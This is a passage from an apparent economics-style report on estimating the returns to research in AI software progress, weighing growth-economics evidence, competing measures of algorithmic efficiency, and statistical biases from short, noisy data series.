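METR has a good reason for leaving out the early records. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) classified the ideas behind 77 records and found only one idea original to the speedrun among the first 20 records. The other ideas were mostly techniques applied or adapted from elsewhere, so the $50,000 omits the cost of inventing them. Counting that work would lower the estimate of β and raise r, but nobody recorded how much there was.

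## The case for borrowing estimates from the economics of ideas

The third approach to estimating r borrows methods and starting values for λ, β or r itself from economists who study research. These economists can compare many countries and industries, and some of their records start in the 1930s. If most fields follow the same law of motion, a value that holds for crops, medicine and computer chips should be a safer first guess for AI than one fitted to a few AI observations.

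### Measuring research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. Romer's model predicts that this number stays constant, but they found that it fell sharply almost everywhere they looked.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That is a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year, and it held steady for nearly half a century. But each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year.

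"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses total factor productivity (TFP) to measure progress in the US economy as a whole. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth has slowed somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year.

These figures imply a value for r if we assume λ = 1. Research productivity then equals θ A^(−β), so β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which A rises. For chips, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.19, and r is about 5.1. For the US economy between 1930 and 2015, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a β of 3.1 under the same assumption, which makes r about 0.32.

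Research productivity fell steeply in both cases, but one r is 16 times the other because the researchers made very different amounts of progress in the meantime. Transistor counts rose about a millionfold, while a β of 3.1 and a 41-fold fall in research productivity imply that TFP only roughly tripled. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find in a field where r is still well above 1.

Bloom and colleagues studied single technologies because national totals can show research productivity falling even when it is constant for each product. This can happen if a growing research workforce spreads over more kinds of product, so that the number of researchers per product stays the same. They found that productivity fell within single technologies too, by about 5% a year for crop seeds and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms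 they examined.

### Averages across many studies

Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, pooled published estimates of φ, which equals 1 − β. They used meta-regression, treating each estimate as one observation and looking for features of the studies that explain why the estimates differ. The average φ is around 0.8, so β is about 0.2.

Erdil and colleagues say that a 2020 companion analysis of λ by the same two economists found fairly strong diminishing returns. The average λ is around 0.2, so doubling research effort raises the rate of progress by only about 15%.

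Dividing the average λ by the average β gives an r of 1, exactly the threshold, but this result is too fragile to use. With λ at 0.2, r would be 0.67 if φ were 0.7, and 2 if φ were 0.9. *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017), an earlier version of the analysis, reported a confidence interval for φ that extended above 1. When φ is above 1, β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier, and a constant research effort would produce ever faster growth.

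The pooled λ of 0.2 also conflicts with the US figure, which assumes a λ of 1. Because TFP growth slowed over the period, r depends on λ, and using 0.2 instead of 1 lowers r from 0.32 to about 0.2.

Some of the disagreement about φ comes from how economists measure ideas and whose ideas they count. The average estimate is higher in studies that use the patent stock as the pool of knowledge and in studies that account for foreign research, and lower in studies that cover only rich countries.

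Porter and Stern (2000), in *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function*, used patents that the US patent office granted to foreign establishments to separate the effect of a country's own ideas from the effect of everyone else's. They found that a country's research productivity rises in proportion to its own stock of ideas. Taken alone, this implies β = 0, as in Romer's model. But a larger worldwide stock either made no difference or made new patents harder to obtain, because it raised the standard for novelty. The exponent for one country is therefore a poor guide to what happens when all countries advance together, and the same would apply to estimates from a single AI company.

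Porter and Stern also found only a weak link between patents and overall productivity growth. This helps explain why estimates of β can be near zero when based on patents but 3 when based on TFP.

### The role of research equipment

Counting researchers leaves out the equipment they use. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated the stock of US research capital, which includes laboratories, instruments and computers. They added up past investment and assumed that 15% of the stock wears out each year. Between 1968 and 2019 this stock grew by 3.4% a year, while the number of researchers grew by 2.1%.

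One study, using patent applications as the measure of output, estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and researchers of 0.7 to 0.8. This elasticity measures how readily one input can replace the other. A value below 1 means that a shortage of either input limits research, however plentiful the other is. For example, if both inputs start with equal weight and the elasticity is 0.75, adding unlimited researchers to a fixed stock of equipment could raise research effort at most eightfold.

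If the same were true of AI, with compute in place of laboratory equipment, adding AI researchers without adding chips would eventually achieve little. The feedback loop could then stall even with an r above 1, unless better software also reduced the compute needed for experiments.

Growiec and colleagues conclude that research capital has been scarce and that ideas have not become harder to find. Once they account for capital, the productivity of US research fluctuates around a constant level.

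Their data also show how much r depends on the choice of inputs. The stock of patents in force grew by 2.4% a year, while its growth per researcher, calculated from new applications, fell by 1.3% a year. If λ = 1, β is about 0.53 and r is about 1.9. Giving capital and researchers equal weight in research effort lowers r to about 1.2, because capital grew faster.

### Parameter values in the GATE model

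*GATE* (2025), a model that Epoch AI built to simulate the economic effects of AI automation, is a useful example of how analysts borrow parameters. It takes the law of motion for software from growth economics, but not the numbers. These come mostly from the software studies by Erdil and colleagues, in four steps:

1. The Stockfish study supplies a λ of about 0.4.
2. Estimates for several kinds of software, including computer vision and chess, supply an r of about 1.25. Dividing 0.4 by 1.25 gives β = 0.32. (GATE writes β as φ.)
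3. Research effort in GATE is spending, so the modellers multiply 0.4 by 0.35, their figure for how much research labour rises, in per cent, when spending rises by 1%. This gives λ = 0.14.
4. They choose θ so that a budget of $5 billion a year produces an initial growth rate of 70%. The result is about 0.031.

One table in the paper gives the default λ as 0.0625 instead of 0.14. This is probably a misprint, since 0.14 appears in the text and in the calculation of θ, while 0.0625 matches the text's low case.

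A more serious problem is that GATE treats 0.4 as the return to human labour, but the Stockfish study measured effort by the number of tests run each day. The factor of 0.35 converts money into labour, so applying it to an exponent for computer tests mixes two inputs.

The conversion also changes the returns. Measured against spending, r is 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44, so doubling the budget eventually raises software efficiency by only 35%. A low r is reasonable while part of any extra spending goes to higher salaries. But if AI systems did the research, better software would directly increase the supply of researchers, and the relevant r would be closer to 1.25. Both figures come from the same parameters, but they are on opposite sides of the threshold.

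GATE applies the same λ to research on computer hardware, with an r of 5.2, which Davidson estimated from graphics processors made between 2006 and 2022. This is close to the 5.1 implied by the Moore's law figures.

### Production functions for AI progress

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, applied a method from economics to the history of AI. In their model, AI output is proportional to K^α L^(1−α), where K is the stock of computing power and L is the number of people in relevant occupations. They set α at 0.2 because payroll accounts for about 80% of the value added by US research and development organisations, and fitted only the overall level of the curve to the data.

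Computing power doubled about every two years, so its value raised to the power of 0.2 doubled about every ten years, roughly as fast as AI papers and patents. Performance on AI benchmarks grew much faster, doubling every two and a half to three years in an index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets.

They suggest that AI's share of all computing has risen, so their series understates the growth of K. Between 2010 and 2022, the chip designer Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% to 18% of US investment in computer equipment. Their suggestion is plausible, but it means that the model fits recent benchmarks only with adjusted inputs. They also warn that several decades of annual data amount to a small sample, because each year closely resembles the last.

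The model has no β, meaning that past discoveries don't make later ones harder, so it can't be used to estimate r. It does include a weight for compute that can be used in the index of research effort. Suppose an AI company's staff doubles each year, its compute grows 3.3-fold and efficiency triples. The ratio estimate of r is about 1.4 with a weight of 0.2 on compute, compared with 1.07 with a weight of two-thirds. But the lower weight comes from ordinary research organisations, and AI companies probably spend a much larger share of their research budgets on compute.

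### Objections to the economic evidence

Several critics dispute the measurements behind the economists' results. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue that the findings depend on what counts as one idea. Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors.

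This is a good objection to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it barely affects the estimate of r, which is about 5 either way. Both figures follow from the same law of motion with λ = 1 and β at about 0.21. Under that law, growth per researcher falls in proportion to A^0.21, while the number of transistors added per researcher rises in proportion to A^0.79. Since A rose about 1.16 million-fold, growth per researcher fell by a factor of 18 and transistors added per researcher rose by a factor of about 64,000.

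The criticism has more force in medicine, where it is unclear what A should be. Bloom and colleagues used years of life saved for medicine but percentage growth for chips. Guzey and colleagues calculate that medical research productivity fell 1.9-fold if ideas raise life expectancy by a fixed percentage, but rose 1.2-fold if life expectancy is the logarithm of the number of ideas.

They also reject TFP as a measure of innovation. Growiec and colleagues partly share this concern and cite a finding that about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2015 came from market share moving between firms. If that had been true since the 1930s, research would have produced only half of the measured growth, and the US estimate of r would fall from 0.32 to about 0.16.

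Other economists question whether ideas are getting harder to find. The US Census Bureau issued two such papers in 2025: *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, and *The Rising Returns to R&D: Ideas Are Not Getting Harder to Find*, by Ando, Bessen and Wang. If something unrelated to research has been slowing growth, TFP understates what researchers achieve, and the estimate of 0.32 is too low.

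The count of researchers is also uncertain, because it is research spending divided by average earnings. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2023), who argue that the researchers a field adds as it expands may be less productive than the average. In that case, research effort has grown more slowly than estimated. If everyone added since the 1930s had been half as productive as the original workforce, US research effort would have risen 12-fold instead of 23-fold, and r would be 0.39 instead of 0.32.

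Copies of an AI system would all be equally capable, so automated research would not have this decline in quality. An r estimated from human headcounts could therefore be too low for forecasting automated research, even if it described the past correctly.

### How AI differs from older fields

The economic data support very different values of r, depending on the field and the measures. All the values below assume λ = 1:

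| Field | Measure of progress | Measure of effort | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | TFP | Research spending divided by earnings | 0.32 |
| US economy, 1968–2019 | Patents in force | Researchers and research capital, equally weighted | 1.2 |
| US economy, 1968–2019 | Patents in force | Researchers | 1.9 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | Researchers | 5.1 |

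This range is wider than that of the published central estimates for AI, which run from 0.8 to 4. Anyone who borrows a value must decide which of these cases AI resembles, and that choice largely determines the estimate.

AI is a young field, and it is unclear whether it behaves like a single technology or a series of them. Guzey and colleagues quote Bloom as saying that progress in individual fields is bound to slow, and that what matters is whether enough new ones appear. The history of transistor counts covers one product, whereas AI developers may keep finding new kinds of method, as they did with reasoning models. If they do, the decline in research productivity within any one method may overstate β for AI as a whole.

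Research effort in AI has also grown far faster than in the older fields. US research effort took about 25 years to triple, while staff at leading AI companies has doubled or tripled every year. An estimate of λ from slow-growing fields may not hold when a workforce expands this quickly.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the possibility that a growing population of AI researchers would first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide among many workers, so the benefit of adding researchers would shrink as their number grew. In one version of this model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the growth rate by 10%, but doubling it from one million to two million raises it by only 5%, so no constant λ can describe both.

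Compute has no close equivalent in most of the older data. The elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 covers research equipment of every kind, from telescopes to office computers, and AI researchers may be better or worse at working around a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity for AI itself by modeling AI company records.

Progress in AI software is measured in units more like the number of transistors on a chip than a count of patents or a residual from national accounts, since software efficiency and transistor counts can both multiply many times over within a few years. But the r for chips does not fit AI's record. If research effort tripled every year and r were 5.1, software efficiency in balanced growth would rise about 270-fold a year. With the US economy's r of 0.32, it would rise by about 42% a year. The measured rise is roughly threefold a year, so even AI's short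 record makes both values unlikely, unless AI has been very far from balanced growth.

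## How the measure of progress changes the estimate

The threefold yearly rise in software efficiency is one of several published rates, which range from 1.5-fold to about 60-fold. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count as progress. For the same growth in research effort, that choice alone can move r from well below 1 to well above it.

### Changing the unit

Measuring progress by A^2 instead of A doubles the estimate of r. More generally, if an analyst uses B = A^m, then the growth rate of B is g_B = m g_A, and the ratio estimate becomes m times as large.

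Fitting the law of motion to the whole series does not avoid the problem. Substituting A = B^(1/m) gives

(dB/dt)/B = mθ B^(−β/m) I^λ

The duplication exponent is still λ, but the fishing-out exponent is now β/m. Dividing the first by the second again gives m times the original r.

Two common measures of AI capability show how much m can vary. One is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that 1% more training compute raises the time horizon by about 0.45%. If better algorithms work just like extra compute, the time horizon rises in proportion to A^0.45.

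The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of this score and estimate that it rises in proportion to A^6.5. If r is 1 when progress is measured in compute, then for the same history r is 0.45 when progress is measured in time horizons and 6.5 when it is measured in exponentiated ECI.

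The value of r above which progress accelerates depends on how progress is measured. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and a 1% rise in the chosen measure raises research effort by s%, progress speeds up when s × r is greater than 1. The usual threshold of r = 1 assumes that s = 1. An estimate of r therefore means little unless the analyst also states the measure and the value of s.

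### How researchers measure the rate

The oldest method fixes a target and tracks the compute needed to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown reported in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022) used a statistical model to divide improvements in image classification between compute, data and algorithms. It found that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. If the number of authors grows as in the earlier computer vision example, using the 1.7-fold rate instead of the 2.5-fold rate would lower r from about 1.4 to 0.8.

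For language models, the closest equivalent to a fixed accuracy is a fixed pretraining loss, which measures a model's error when it predicts text. The 2024 estimate of threefold a year uses this measure. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, put the rate at 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

**Time horizons.** Whitfill and colleagues infer efficiency from the time horizon, which depends on skills acquired in post-training (the later phases that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant) as well as in pretraining. A rough version of their calculation has three steps:

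1. The time horizon grew about 3.2-fold a year, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This is a continuous growth rate of 1.16.
2. Dividing 1.16 by 0.454, the estimated effect of compute on the time horizon, gives 2.56. This is the combined growth rate of compute and efficiency.
3. If training compute grew fourfold a year, its growth rate was 1.39. Subtracting this leaves 1.17 for efficiency, or about 3.2-fold a year.

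Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5-fold from their own data on models and compute, with a 95% interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. The result is sensitive to the 0.454, which comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. If the true figure were 0.35, the rough calculation would give about sevenfold.

**Linked benchmark scores.** Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because models go from failing nearly every question to answering nearly all of them correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the ECI, combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to assign each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's predicted score is 50% when the two are equal, and it rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover,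 the method can compare models that never took the same test.

The resulting scale has no natural unit. Doubling every capability and difficulty, and halving the steepness of every curve, would fit the scores equally well. Ho and colleagues fix the unit and the zero point by choosing one benchmark as a reference. They then relate capability C to training compute F with the equation

C = k log F + b

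Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within a family gives an estimate of k, since these models share the same training methods. The average k is 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 cancels the arbitrary unit of capability and gives a continuous growth rate of 1.77, or about sixfold a year.

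There were only three families to estimate k from. The Llama 2 family implies progress of about fourfold a year and the Llama 3.1 family about 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is from 1-fold (no progress at all) to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues also tried several variations on the same capability scores:

| Method | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Most capable models, k from three families | 6× |
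| The same, with distilled models included | 5× |
| Models with the best algorithms for their date, k from three families | 9× |
| Most capable models, k from all models with compute estimates | 2.7× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10× (median) |
| A single regression on compute and release date | 20× |

The 2.7-fold estimate is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so comparing models of all ages attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. The regression also does not separate compute from algorithms well, yet it gives the highest rate in the table. All of these rates come from one set of scores, but if research effort triples every year, r is 0.9 with the lowest rate and 2.7 with the highest.

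**Catch-up.** In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, measured how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. At each of several levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks, MIRI fitted a trend line to the models that needed less training compute than any earlier model to reach that level.

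The median rate across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is 57-fold. Individual levels range from twofold to about 30,000-fold. The highest figure comes from six models released within seven months, and leaving out that level would lower the weighted average to about 25-fold. A critic argued that the results depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models with unusually large compute budgets for their ability. Excluding both lowered the weighted average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. The wide spread between levels is a more serious weakness. MIRI itself forecast a 20-fold rate for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

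In a 2026 overview for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess is that progress across all of training, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. He presents this as a personal judgement that could easily change. One comparison in the overview implies a lower rate of two- to fivefold a year. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a more recent open model, used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge.

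### What each rate implies for r

If research effort triples every year and growth is balanced, r is the logarithm of the yearly gain divided by the logarithm of 3:

| Measure of progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss, small models | 1.5× | 0.37 |
| Pretraining loss, frontier-scale models | 2.5× | 0.83 |
| Pretraining loss, 2024 estimate | 3× | 1.00 |
| Time horizons | 3.5× | 1.14 |
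| Linked benchmark scores | 6× | 1.63 |
| Ho's best guess for all training | 10× | 2.10 |
| Catch-up to earlier models | 16× to 60× | 2.5 to 3.7 |

Because estimates of r use the logarithm of the rate of progress, moving from threefold to tenfold progress only about doubles r, not the several-fold increase that Ho's overview for Epoch AI suggests. Even so, the central figures fall on both sides of the threshold, and the interval for time horizons alone runs from 0.6 to 3.3.

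### Why the rates differ

Pretraining loss does not capture improvements made after pretraining, such as the roughly tenfold efficiency gain on difficult science and mathematics questions that Ho's overview attributes to early reasoning models. Measures based on benchmarks include this gain, but when they compare only training compute, they omit the extra compute a reasoning model uses each time it answers a question.

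Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would exaggerate progress. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report with those they do not. Estimated capability was higher on the reported ones by only about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Reproducing a capability is easier than reaching it for the first time. Once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its outputs, which is called distillation. Ho's overview gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of a language model called BERT using only 3% as much training compute. The implied 33-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not exist.

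Differences in timing can distort catch-up rates even more. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating this as a monthly trend would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, per year. More likely, OpenAI was already more efficient than xAI.

**Data.** Most of these measures attribute any gain not explained by compute to algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that this label is misleading because much of the gain comes from better training data. He thinks few recent changes to the algorithms themselves have had a large effect, and that the main exceptions, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, also depend on suitable data.

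*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion. The experiment separated the changes in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a recent open model, from the change in training data between 2019 and 2025. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages linked on Reddit. The 2025 dataset was drawn from the whole internet, with a trained classifier used to select useful text. Under an interpretation the article calls naive, better data accounted for most of the progress.

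Whether to count better data as progress depends partly on how the analyst measures research effort. If half of the doublings behind the sixfold rate came from better data, removing them would cut r from 1.63 to 0.82. Keeping them is reasonable if research effort includes the work of producing the data. According to Ho's overview, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and outside suppliers who do not appear in the companies' headcounts do much of that work. If this spending has grown faster than staff and compute, leaving it out makes the estimate of r too high.

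A forecast of automated research also depends on whether AI could do the data work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering web text provides a one-time gain, while AI systems could help design the practice problems used in post-training. An analyst could therefore reasonably exclude gains from filtering from A and include gains from practice problems.

### Matching the measure to the question

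The catch-up rate, including distillation, is the appropriate measure for estimating how soon other developers could reproduce a dangerous capability. It is a poor measure of how fast the most capable models improve, because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. Time horizons and linked benchmark scores are better measures of that improvement. Researchers can measure differences in pretraining loss directly by training old and new designs side by side, but pretraining loss is a weak indicator of whether a model can do research.

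A forecast of automated research depends on how much research a fixed stock of chips can do, so training efficiency is only indirectly relevant. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, says that some past efficiency gains might not have appeared if compute had not been growing.

Better software can increase the research done on a fixed number of chips by reducing the compute each AI researcher needs or by making it more capable. Prices reflect the cost of running a model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, based on open models and adjusted for falling hardware prices, that efficiency improves about threefold a year. This matches the pretraining figure, but perhaps by coincidence, because prices and pretraining loss measure different things. A measure of running costs should include gains from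 distillation, since a smaller model with the same ability lets the same chips run more copies.

Greater capability is harder to convert into research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite work from 2023 implying that one more ECI point is worth roughly 15% to 35% more compute for running AI researchers. They estimate that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so one doubling is worth between one and two doublings of the number of AI researchers. If AI did all the research, the threshold for r would then be between about 0.5 and 1, and even the 0.83 in the table might be enough for acceleration. The conversion is fragile because, as Cunningham and colleagues warn, the underlying estimates are out of date and come from separate studies of different tasks and models.

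A general index may also count the wrong skills. The feedback loop depends on the capabilities that help with AI research, and progress in these could be faster or slower than average. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected from their overall scores on a test of software engineering, and worse on a test of identifying places from images. Only the first skill is of much use for improving algorithms. METR measures time horizons on software tasks, so they are closer to the capabilities that matter for the forecast.

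An analyst must use the same measure of progress throughout the calculation. With r = 1, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since early 2025, based on a productivity survey that they think exaggerates the benefit. Replacing threefold progress with tenfold would raise r to 2.1 and lower the required gain to about 7%, which is below their 9% estimate and would reverse their conclusion.

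That substitution is valid only if the assumed effect of compute on capability stays the same. In the equation C = k log F + b, the growth rate of efficiency is the yearly rise in b divided by k, so a low estimate of k produces a high r. The calculation then multiplies r by k, because k is also the effect of efficiency on capability. This cancels k and leaves the yearly rise in b divided by the growth of research effort. If the tenfold rate is high only because k is low, the required gain in productivity does not change. It falls only if capability at a fixed amount of compute is rising faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

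## Short series and measurement noise

Even when analysts agree on how to measure AI progress, they have few data points. Deep learning took off only in 2012, so a yearly series contains about fourteen growth rates. Companies also release models at irregular intervals. Calculating a model's efficiency requires knowing its training compute, and published figures have been scarce since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the growth of efficiency inside AI companies one of the biggest unknowns and ask the companies to release data on it.

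With so few models, small choices can change the result greatly. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) finds that the compute needed for image classification halved every 7.7 months at an accuracy of 60%, every 5.4 months at 84% and every 0.67 months at 88%. If research effort grew at 0.64 a year, as in the earlier computer vision example, r would be 1.7 at 60% accuracy and 19 at 88%. Only recent models reach 88%, so the figures for that accuracy probably reflect a handful of models over a short period.

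The study of linked benchmark scores has the same weakness. When Ho and colleagues directly compared models trained with similar compute, they found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units of capability a year, while their main estimate was about 0.3.

### The main historical series

Most estimates of r for language models depend on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, taken from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. The results measure how well each model predicts text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection. Only about 231 models had all the information the analysis required, and few dated from before 2017. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more.

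Ho and colleagues then fitted an equation that relates a model's error to its size, its training data and its date. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the law of motion, it is

L = a N^(−p) e^(−ut) + b D^(−q) e^(−vt)

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), D is the amount of training text, and t is the date in years. The first term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the second is the error due to its limited data. As algorithms improve, both terms shrink over time, as if N were growing at a rate of u/p a year and D at v/q. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the growth rate of efficiency is the sum of the two:

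g_A = u/p + v/q

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. A halving time of 8 months is a continuous growth rate of 1.04 a year. If research effort grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year, slightly more than doubling each year, then r, the ratio of the two growth rates, is 1.22, with a range of 0.70 to 1.96. Even with the effort figure treated as exact, this range includes values above 1, which imply acceleration, and values below 1, which imply slowdown.

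Those figures come from the March 2024 version of the paper. Ho and colleagues replaced the interval in the published NeurIPS version with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. The new interval is wider mainly because it combines many versions of the equation, while the old one used only their preferred version.

| Version of the paper | Months to halve compute | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024, preferred equation | 8 (5 to 14) | 1.22 (0.70 to 1.96) |
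| March 2024, ten best equations combined | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 1.25 (0.56 to 6.5) |
| NeurIPS, preferred equation | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 1.60 (0.87 to 2.97) |
| NeurIPS, headline figure | 8 (2 to 22) | 1.22 (0.44 to 4.9) |

The equation assumes a constant rate of progress, so Ho and colleagues also tested whether the rate had changed at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced difference only for 2017, and they say the test had too little data to detect small changes.

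A larger dataset would not remove every error. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the equation assumes that all models of the same date have equally good algorithms. Some developers have better algorithms than others, and this may affect how much data they use. If those with better algorithms use less data, the fit understates the value of data, q, and therefore overstates progress, v/q. Experiments with fixed algorithms put q at around 0.37, while the fit gives about 0.04. If the experimental value is right, the fit overstates progress ninefold, but Whitfill stresses that the two values could differ for many reasons besides this bias. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data.

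Whitfill also ran simulations with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when better algorithms tended to be paired with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they tended to be paired with more (a correlation of 0.5). The same proportional error would make an estimate of r about twice its true value in the first case and about a third of it in the second.

### Errors in measured effort

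A constant undercount of researchers does no harm, but errors that vary from year to year make the measured series jump about in ways that have no effect on progress. A regression then finds that effort matters less than it does. Statisticians call this attenuation. If the errors are random, the expected estimate is

estimated λ = λ × V/(V + W)

Error in measuring research effort biases the estimate of λ toward zero. The size of the bias depends on W, the variance of the error in log effort, relative to V, the variance of the part of true log effort that does not move in line with log efficiency. If effort typically departs from its usual relationship with efficiency by 20%, and the headcount used to measure effort is also typically wrong by 20%, then V and W are equal and the estimate of λ is half the true value. Collecting more years of equally poor data makes the estimate more precise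 but does not reduce this bias.

The effect on r is smaller, because the estimate of β also changes. Effort and efficiency tend to rise together, so when one is badly measured, the coefficient on the other absorbs some of its effect. In balanced growth, both exponents shrink by the same proportion and r stays the same, but away from balanced growth r can be badly wrong. Suppose the true values are close to those fitted for Stockfish, with λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 and efficiency growing 2.4 times as fast as effort. If measurement error halves the estimate of λ to 0.2, the estimate of β falls only to about 0.42, and r drops from 0.8 to 0.48.

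### Errors in measured efficiency

An error in A has a different effect because analysts use each reading twice, as the starting level for the next period and as the value they subtract from the following reading to calculate growth. A reading that is too high therefore overstates the starting level and understates the growth that follows, which makes it look as if easy ideas are running out.

Suppose that research effort is constant and efficiency doubles every year, so the true β is zero. The analyst misreads one value by 25%:

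| Year | True efficiency | Measured efficiency | Measured growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | – |

True growth is 0.69 in both years, but measured growth falls from 0.92 to 0.47 as measured efficiency rises 2.5-fold. The implied β is ln(0.92/0.47)/ln 2.5, or about 0.73. If λ = 1, the analyst would report an r of about 1.4, even though progress is not getting harder.

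With only two periods, an error in the other direction would have the opposite effect. If the analyst had read 1.6 instead of 2.5, growth would have appeared to speed up. In a longer series, these errors do not cancel out. Growth looks too slow after a reading above the trend and too fast after one below it, so both errors make higher efficiency appear to go with slower growth.

The false effect can be large. Suppose efficiency doubles every year, effort grows steadily, and small measurement errors are the only departures from the two trends. A regression on a long run of yearly data would then give a β of about 1/0.69, or 1.4, whatever the true value. The estimate of λ would adjust so that r equalled the ratio of the two growth rates. An analyst might take this match as independent confirmation of the ratio estimate, although the exponents would come entirely from noise.

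More elaborate models do not necessarily solve this problem. When setting out their methods, Erdil and colleagues assume the measurement problems have already been dealt with, and their noise models treat every fluctuation in A as a real change in efficiency.

### Unrelated series that both rise

Two series can appear closely related simply because both have drifted over time. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974), Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, and regressed one on the other. A standard test that should have given a false positive 5% of the time gave one about three-quarters of the time.

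The test fails because it treats each observation as new evidence. A random walk that is above its average this year will probably be above it next year too, so fifty observations may contain only a few independent pieces of information.

A good fit in a regression of the logarithm of AI efficiency on the logarithm of research effort is weak evidence that the two are related, because almost anything that grew steadily through the 2010s would fit well, including quantities unrelated to AI. The usual precaution is to regress changes in efficiency on changes in effort, but this discards the long-run relationship between the two series and makes measurement errors larger relative to the remaining variation.

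The law of motion offers some protection because its left-hand side is a growth rate, which usually trends much less than the level. Evidence that looks strong in levels can become weak in growth rates. US productivity and research effort rose together for decades, but when Erdil and colleagues tested whether effort had any influence on productivity growth over 66 yearly intervals, the p-value was 0.13. They conclude that the data alone give only weak evidence that the measured research effort affected productivity at all.

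### One large jump

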